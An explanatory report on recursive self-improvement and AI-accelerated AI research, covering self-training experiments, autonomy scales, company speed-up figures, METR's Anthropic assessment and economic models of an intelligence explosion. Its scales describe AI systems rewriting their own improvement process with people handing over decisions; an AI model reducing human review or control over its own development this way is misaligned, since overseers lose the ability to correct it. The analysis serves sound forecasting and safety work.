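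Recursive Harness Self-Improvement is a method meant to improve both an agent's work and the training data that comes from it. An agent's records can become training examples for a later model, so a harness that leads to better work should also produce better examples. The method rewrites only the prompt that organises the agent's work, compares each revision with earlier ones, and carries nothing but the prompt from round to round. On 30 research tasks written for the experiment, after a few rounds, agents with little reasoning time outperformed agents at the maximum setting, at up to 60% lower cost. These results cover only the agents' work, and testing whether the data is better would require training a model on the records.

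Multi-Agent Self-Supervision includes that training step, and it comes closest to a closed loop. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, used one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as worker, judge and planner. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. The model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself. The plan sets out what each helper does, in what order, and what it reports back.
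2. The team carries out the plan on a research task. The model compares the result with its best so far and revises the plan, about ten times in all.
3. The team carries out the best plan 18 times. The model ranks the results, and the researchers' code fine-tunes it on the records of up to 15 of the best.
4. The new model takes over all three roles for the next cycle.

The training records leave out the plan, so the model has to learn to organise the work without one. The first cycle used 119 records from eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

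Lee, Xu and colleagues ran two cycles and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the results on three new tasks. After one cycle, the model beat the original in 53.9% of the judgements. After two, it beat the original in 69.9% and its immediate predecessor in 60.8%. The second cycle therefore brought a larger gain than the first, as one would hope to see in an accelerating loop, but three tasks are too few to establish that pattern. The model's agreement with the outside judges improved mostly in the first cycle, from 73% to 91%, and reached 93% after the second.

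Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score on MLR-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, rose by half over the two cycles, and the score on ScienceAgentBench rose from 28.8% to 31.7%. Scores on the two coding benchmarks, where a program can check the answers, did not improve.

In the swap test, the original model and its first successor each wrote plans for the same 12 tasks, and the original model carried out both sets. The successor's plans won 64% of the comparisons. In another test, both models carried out the successor's plans, and the successor won 71%. So one cycle produced a model that was better at carrying out plans and apparently better at making them. However, the successor had trained on eight of the 12 tasks, so it may have learned about those tasks as well as about planning. GPT-5.5, which judged the results, had also written the tasks. The comparison covers only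 the first cycle, so it cannot show whether the planning advantage grew in the second.

People still chose the subjects, the harness and the training settings, and they told the planner to concentrate on how the helpers pass information to each other. None of these could change between cycles.

In other systems that ran several rounds, the gains shrank or reversed. Over three rounds, Chen and colleagues' ECG-RSI, which works with electrocardiograms, cut its error rate on the questions that guided the loop from 39.6% to 21.3%, but its gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.1 points, then 3.0, then 0.4. DataFoundry was at its best after two rounds, and a third cut its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. These loops were not accelerating, though the builders may not have become worse, since the easy improvements may have run out.

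### Scales that grade self-improvement

Researchers have published several scales for such systems, including two from 2026 with five levels each. They grade different things, so the same level number can have different meanings.

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, posted in August, grades a system by who proposes, applies and validates the changes, and by whether the system can rewrite its own improvement procedure:

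- Level 1: people make every change.
- Level 2: the system suggests changes, and people validate and apply them.
- Level 3: the system does all three, but its improvement procedure stays fixed.
- Level 4: the system also rewrites that procedure, and keeps making progress within a limited field.
- Level 5: its ability to improve carries over to many different fields.

The other scale comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September paper by 35 Chinese researchers. It grades how many decisions people have handed over, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026):

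- Level 1: AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- Level 2: AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
- Level 3: AI decides what to learn next.
- Level 4: AI decides how to adapt after deployment.
- Level 5: AI can redesign the improvement process.

Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release. The researchers placed 491 published papers on this scale. About 370 were at Levels 1 and 2, and 29 were at Level 5.

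Applied to the five experiments, the definitions give roughly these levels:

| Experiment | What carried over | Rounds | Trend in the gains | August scale | September scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSI-Dojo | Weights trained on stronger models' sessions | 1 | Only one gain | 1–2 | 1 |
| Frontis-MA1 | Weights trained on stronger models' work, then on its own | 1 | Only one gain | 1–2 | 1 |
| SIA | Harness and added weights | Several | Stalled, then resumed with training | 3 | 2 |
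| Recursive Harness Self-Improvement | Revised prompt | A few | Rose within a few rounds | 3 | 2 |
| Multi-Agent Self-Supervision | Weights trained on its own work | 2 | Larger in the second cycle, on three tasks | 3 | 2 |

Neither scale measures how good the evidence is. Hyperagents can rewrite its own editor, which puts it at about Level 4 on the August scale and Level 5 on the September one. Multi-Agent Self-Supervision ranks lower on both because its procedure is fixed, but it ran the stricter test of whether the builder got better. A system reaches Level 5 because it can redesign the process, whether or not the redesign helps. That is why 29 papers can be at Level 5 even though, as The Rundown AI notes, sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem.

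Another taxonomy, described in *CARE* (2026), grades systems only by human involvement. It separates systems in which people review every update, those in which people only oversee the loop and control deployment, and those that run without people. Such labels can leave out much of the work people do. In one robotics study that Chen and colleagues cite, people repaired the harness about twice for every change the system accepted, and after 123 rounds the robot had never completed its target task.

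### What no public study has shown

No public study has had models build their successors over many generations, at frontier scale and across pre-training, post-training, inference and the harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds and Hyperagents for 100, but both changed only the software around a fixed model. Multi-Agent Self-Supervision changed the model, but only for two cycles and through a small set of added parameters. None of the five experiments pre-trained a base model or used faster chip code to speed up its own next round.

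AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is one link between the parts, but the 1% it saves in training time doesn't make a model better at finding the next kernel.

Showing that gains compound would take a series of swap tests in which each generation beats the previous one by an increasingly wide margin. Of the 90 studies in the audit that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, only 20 met even the more basic standard of running the whole loop at least twice and testing the results independently.

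Cost is part of the reason. A full training run of Olmo 3 costs $2.75 million, so a swap test with three runs for each of the two builders would cost about $16.5 million and compare only one pair of generations. A developer could run the test much more cheaply on models with a billion parameters or fewer, but the agent that builds the better small model may not build the better large one.

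## How much AI has sped up research inside AI companies

A swap test on frontier models may cost too much for outsiders, but the companies that build those models can observe whether their own research is speeding up. Figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI range from about 2 times to 12 times, mostly because they measure different things. Lines of code are the easiest to count, while how fast the models improve matters most and is the hardest to measure.

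### Code and experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much time the company saved, because engineers also decide what to build, check that it works, and still direct and review what Claude writes. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

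Output per person is a slightly better measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code, not just suggest it. It climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code but not its quality.

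The overstatement could be large. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what happens if the rest of an engineer's work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose programming used to take half the engineer's time, and every finished project needs the same mix of programming and other work as before. Even if programming became instant, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means the mix has changed, and a lot of the new code is probably code that nobody would have bothered to write before. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.)

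Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error in the company's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would probably not have assigned someone to it for that long, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would exaggerate their value.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that the number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August 2026. Counting experiments measures research more directly than counting code does, but the company's computing supply also grew a lot over the period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. The extra experiments may also be less useful than the earlier ones. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), one Anthropic researcher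 told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement. If they skipped the least promising ideas, they are now testing those.

In a November 2026 update, OpenAI lists code and experiments as outputs of research, alongside an index of its models' capabilities. Only the index measures the goal of the research, which is more capable models.

### What staff believe

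In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most low-value extra work. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

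By October, staff were reporting in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, that the best internal model made them on average about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa writes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls differed too much for the rise from 4 to 12 to count as a trend.

People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

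That result concerned the tools of early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that newer tools do seem to speed developers up. But developers now expected so much from AI that the follow-up trial lost some of them, along with some of the tasks where AI would help most. METR (2026) therefore considers its new estimate a probable lower bound. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Self-reports may therefore overstate the speedup while the controlled trial understates it, and the gap between them could be wide.

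Company surveys have further problems. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing could influence the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind.

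### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it says it has reached that goal. It defines the intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

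OpenAI says it met the goal by its own measurements, but its announcement does not name a test that the intern had to pass. The company reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In total, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

Kahn reports the last figure as three days of "research output", but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran. At eight hours a day, 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. By this measure, an agent that takes twice as long to do the same job counts twice as much. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure indicates how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

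Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an agent to sort researchers' tasks by outcome and by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That fits the definition of an intern, who works under direction, but it gives less confidence that agents can handle tasks that would take a person a few days, which the definition also covers. The analysis also left out tasks with an unclear outcome, many of which may have been failures.

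Anthropic's figures look similar. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks Anthropic's staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged those tasks too, and the tasks staff gave Claude may have changed as it improved.

Agents still lead little of the research at OpenAI. The company sorted the text its agents wrote by phase of work, from deciding what to do to communicating results. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had also grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Shares of text could understate the agents' influence, since an important decision may take only one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

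Agents seem to have replaced help from colleagues. Researchers post less often in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours after attendance fell. Replacing that help removes a real delay, but it is far less than running the research.

Google's figures for AlphaEvolve, such as the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, are more reliable than any of these, but they measure the effects of particular improvements rather than how fast the company's research as a whole is moving.

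### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can write more code and run more experiments without getting a better model any sooner, so research speed should also be judged by how quickly the models improve. One public sign of acceleration is the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete. Anthropic notes that this length now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. That is 1.75 times as fast, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the change.

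METR looked for the cause in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had invited the nonprofit to review its data and interview staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try those models itself.

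Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research group, calls its version the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own, known as AECI. METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025.

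| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

The interval around 1.9 accounts only for error in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore consistent with the pace of progress having barely increased or nearly tripled. Strong models also now get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes it harder to tell the models apart.

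METR suggests two reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

### A faster pace or a single jump

A single large improvement can look like a faster pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts AECI's recent rise at about 29 points a year, based on METR's graph. If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year. If the pace had stayed at 15 but one unusually good model had added 7 points, the year's total would have been 22 points, about 1.5 times the earlier figure, and progress would have returned to 15 points the next year.

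Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump, since it was the first of a new, larger model family. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based only on the models Anthropic has released, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a jump and the pace has otherwise not changed. The unreleased models make that hard to argue because they continued the steeper trend. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

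There may have been both a jump and a lasting increase in pace. On dprkay's redrawn graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raises that figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times. The index has too few models and too much uncertainty to show which explanation is right.

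### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old level. If the pace has instead risen to 1.4 times the old level, the same share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.3 times.

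METR makes clear that the 80% is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Researchers are only one input to progress, so doubling progress would require them to work far more than twice as fast, and METR had no direct measurement of how much faster they worked.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. The acceleration METR describes therefore comes mostly from people working faster with AI, which is the weakest of the three claims about self-improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

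Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, since a list of what worked would help a competitor, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

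METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. These facts give no particular reason to think the estimate is too high or too low, but they do mean that the public evidence for a doubling is a good deal weaker than the evidence METR says it saw.

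### The late arrival of reasoning training

Reasoning models could also explain the faster progress, even if coding agents contributed nothing. OpenAI began releasing these models in late 2024, having trained them with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three measures, two separate lines described progress best. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Other curves also fitted some of the measures well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

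After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled, a change visible in Epoch's public index alone. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company appears to have sped up once. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change may be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving a year later.

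This objection is serious, and the evidence from the unreleased models does not rule it out. That evidence counts against a one-time jump, but nostalgebraist expects a lasting change of pace, because OpenAI's progress also continued along a steeper line after 2024. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is also consistent with this account, because METR's comparison period began in March 2024 and so includes most of OpenAI's faster progress. Including OpenAI's models makes the earlier pace look higher.

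METR's view is also closer to nostalgebraist's than it first appears, because both allow that something other than AI assistance could have started the acceleration in late 2025. They disagree about what was sustaining it a year later. METR says it was mostly AI by then, but its reasons are redacted, so nostalgebraist has no public argument to test.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 base models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Since these are base models, reinforcement learning on reasoning can't be the direct cause, and this looks like a second acceleration at OpenAI.

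The ratio is large because the earlier decline was very slow, so it doesn't mean that research is going seven times as fast. A bigger training run also reduces the error, as would more or better code in the training data. Still, the error data are evidence against the idea that each company speeds up only once.

The next few generations of models should give better evidence of the cause. Anthropic's progress should continue at about the present pace if it gained from reasoning training alone, but the pace should keep rising if AI assistance is the main cause and grows with each model. dprkay's guess that the pace rose from 1.5 to 2 during 2026 would be an early sign of the latter, if more data confirm it.

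### Anthropic's threshold

Whether the pace has really doubled matters for Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if both of these are true:

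1. It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models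 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. The wording still mattered, because "not yet" implied that the company was below a threshold it might already have reached.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, argued that it already had. That conclusion depends on the comparison period. METR used Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic may have had an earlier period of faster progress, in which case a doubling by METR's measure would be less than a doubling by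 the policy's.

The policy also treats a doubling that Anthropic expects the same as one it has observed, so the company can meet the threshold before a doubling appears in its data.

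## From faster work to faster progress: the arithmetic

Anthropic's threshold is about how fast models improve, but most of the figures companies publish measure how fast people work. A speed-up in people's work usually shrinks at each step on the way to better models. Faster coding makes a researcher somewhat faster, faster researchers find better algorithms somewhat sooner, and better algorithms are only one reason models improve.

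### From faster coding to a faster researcher

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when only some of the work gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the tasks that were sped up, and s is how many times faster they became. Suppose a software change takes ten hours: six to write the code, two to review it and two to decide what to build. If an agent makes the writing ten times as fast, the change takes 4.6 hours, an overall speed-up of 2.2. Even if the writing took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.5.

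Anthropic has already run into this limit with code review, and it has added an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they are merged. In the example, cutting review from two hours to half an hour would raise the overall speed-up from 2.2 to 3.2, but people would have to trust the automated reviewer enough to read less themselves. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is worth having, but the test doesn't show that it could replace the engineers.

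Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, whereas engineers write more code when code becomes cheap. Kwa allows for this in estimating what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person means for its researchers. The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

researcher speed-up = M^β

M is how many times more code people produce, and β is the share of their time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, which gives √8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law would allow at most 2 for someone who spent half their time coding. The Cobb-Douglas figure is higher because the formula lets extra code make up for other work. For example, a researcher who can get a custom plotting tool in minutes may need less time to interpret results.

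Kwa also tried other assumptions about how well code can replace other work, and the estimated researcher speed-up barely changed. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would have shifted their time to other tasks, so they would have had to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the speed-up is about 2.8. If code is a good replacement, they would have spent most of their time coding, so coding five times as fast would have been enough, and the speed-up is about 2.9.

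The speed-up is less stable when β changes. It is 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, that people spend their time where it helps research most, and that AI speeds up only coding.

The value of a line of code is the most doubtful of these. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. But if AI made the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone.

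### Adding experiment compute

Researchers who work twice as fast still have to test their ideas, and they may have no more chips to test them on. The Cobb-Douglas formula can combine the two inputs:

algorithmic progress = L^a × C^(1−a)

L is the labour speed-up, C is experiment compute relative to what the company would otherwise have had, and a is the weight on labour. With equal weights, doubling labour alone makes algorithmic progress 1.4 times as fast. Progress becomes twice as fast if labour quadruples, or if labour and compute both double.

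A labour speed-up of 4 means everyone does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and many research steps have to happen in order.

In the Cobb-Douglas form, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Economists use a more general formula when that seems unrealistic. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes

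algorithmic progress = 1 / ( 0.5/L + 0.5/C )

If experiment compute stays the same (C = 1), this is Amdahl's law again, with experiments as the half of the work that doesn't speed up.

| Labour speed-up | Algorithmic progress, Cobb-Douglas | Algorithmic progress, poor substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

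At a labour speed-up of 2, the two columns are so close that they would be hard to distinguish with noisy data, but at 100 they differ by a factor of five. Experience with modest speed-ups is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI did nearly all the research.

Good judgement can reduce the chip time that research needs. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time of the best human experts to reach the same score. But small experiments can mislead. One agent's data-selection program led in small experiments, but its lead disappeared on larger models. When a researcher needs a large run to settle a question, thinking faster can't replace that run.

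### From better algorithms to better models

Models also improve because companies use more computing to train them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, then

overall pace = 2/3 × algorithmic pace + 1/3

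Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55. With that weight, a fourfold labour speed-up makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires a 5.3-fold labour speed-up.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because research also requires other kinds of labour.

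The next table changes one of Greenblatt's assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Labour speed-up that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's values | 5.3 |
| Algorithms account for 80% of progress | 4.4 |
| Algorithms account for 60% of progress | 5.9 |
| Experiment compute also doubles | 3.0 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 21 |
| Labour and compute substitute poorly (σ = 0.5) | Impossible: the limit is 1.8 times the old pace |

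Greenblatt considers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 both somewhat plausible, so the choice of weight alone could change the answer almost sixfold. How well labour can replace compute matters even more, because it determines whether a doubling is possible.

Published estimates differ just as widely. According to Redwood Research, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a labour speed-up of about 8. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company was seeing. If that gain was the fourfold one its staff reported, the company meant a gain of about 40 times. In Greenblatt's formula, a labour speed-up of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast, and would only double it if the labour weight were about 0.25. Greenblatt suspects that the staff survey wasn't measuring a true labour speed-up,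 and guessed that the real one was about 1.55 at the time.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided new evidence on the role of training compute in December 2026, when he published the prediction errors of the company's base models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* and a longer Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also says that algorithms account for most of the recent gains in capability. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run.

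If algorithms accounted for all progress, a doubling would take a labour speed-up of 3.5 instead of 5.3. But a statement about "most" models may not cover the largest. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that it would still be true if the Mythos and Fable models had used more. A smaller model can also learn from text that a larger one generated, in which case its own training run accounts for only part of the computing used to produce it.

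机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. If so, the main limit on a company is how many ideas it can test, rather than how large its final training run can be.

### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra runs the calculation in reverse, to find how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if METR's estimate is right:

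1. Anthropic's progress has doubled, and AI is the main reason.
2. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra's best guess is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3.
3. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour speed-up is the square of that number, or 4 to 9.
4. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the extra labour. After several months at the faster pace, the labour speed-up may need to be about 10.

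Cotra notes that 10 is close to the twelvefold speed-up from Anthropic's staff polls, but with two such rough figures the match adds little.

Squaring greatly increases the uncertainty. The low end of METR's range (1.3) implies a labour speed-up of 1.8, its central estimate (2) implies 4.8 and the high end (3) implies 11.6. These figures assume METR's 80% share for AI, equal weights and Greenblatt's two-thirds share for algorithms, and they make no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration came from reasoning training, the calculation has no valid starting point.

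The third step also assumes that experiment compute has grown no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, while doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46 times. If compute grew in proportion to labour, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration, not 80%. In Cotra's calculation, if algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast and both inputs grew equally, the labour speed-up is 2.5 instead of 6.25.

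An incentive to buy chips doesn't show that Anthropic bought them that fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But fast growth in computing already contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so only growth faster than before could explain an acceleration. The spending total also includes computing for customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it divides its computing, and a few years of such figures could help settle the question.

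Cotra's calculation also tests the poor-substitution model. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, algorithms can never improve more than twice as fast unless experiment compute grows faster too. If AI labour alone has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, that version of the model must be wrong.

### When gains feed back into research

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Economists often describe this with a returns parameter:

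r = doublings of software efficiency / doublings of research effort

Software efficiency is how much capability the algorithms get from a given amount of computing, and research effort is the total research done so far. If efficiency triples (1.58 doublings) while research effort doubles once, r is 1.58.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do research twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency requires total research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 0.5, that factor is 4, so at twice the speed the next doubling takes twice as long as the last. If r is 2, the factor is 1.4, and the next doubling takes 0.7 times as long. The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first took six.

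| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At exactly 1, it continues at a steady exponential pace. Acceleration can't go on forever, because there is a limit to how efficient an algorithm can be.

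Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that r is probably above 1. The paper compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. It infers that once AI can fully automate its own development, systems could become dramatically more capable within months, even without new chips. It also names the fixed supply of computing power as one of two main obstacles to such rapid progress.

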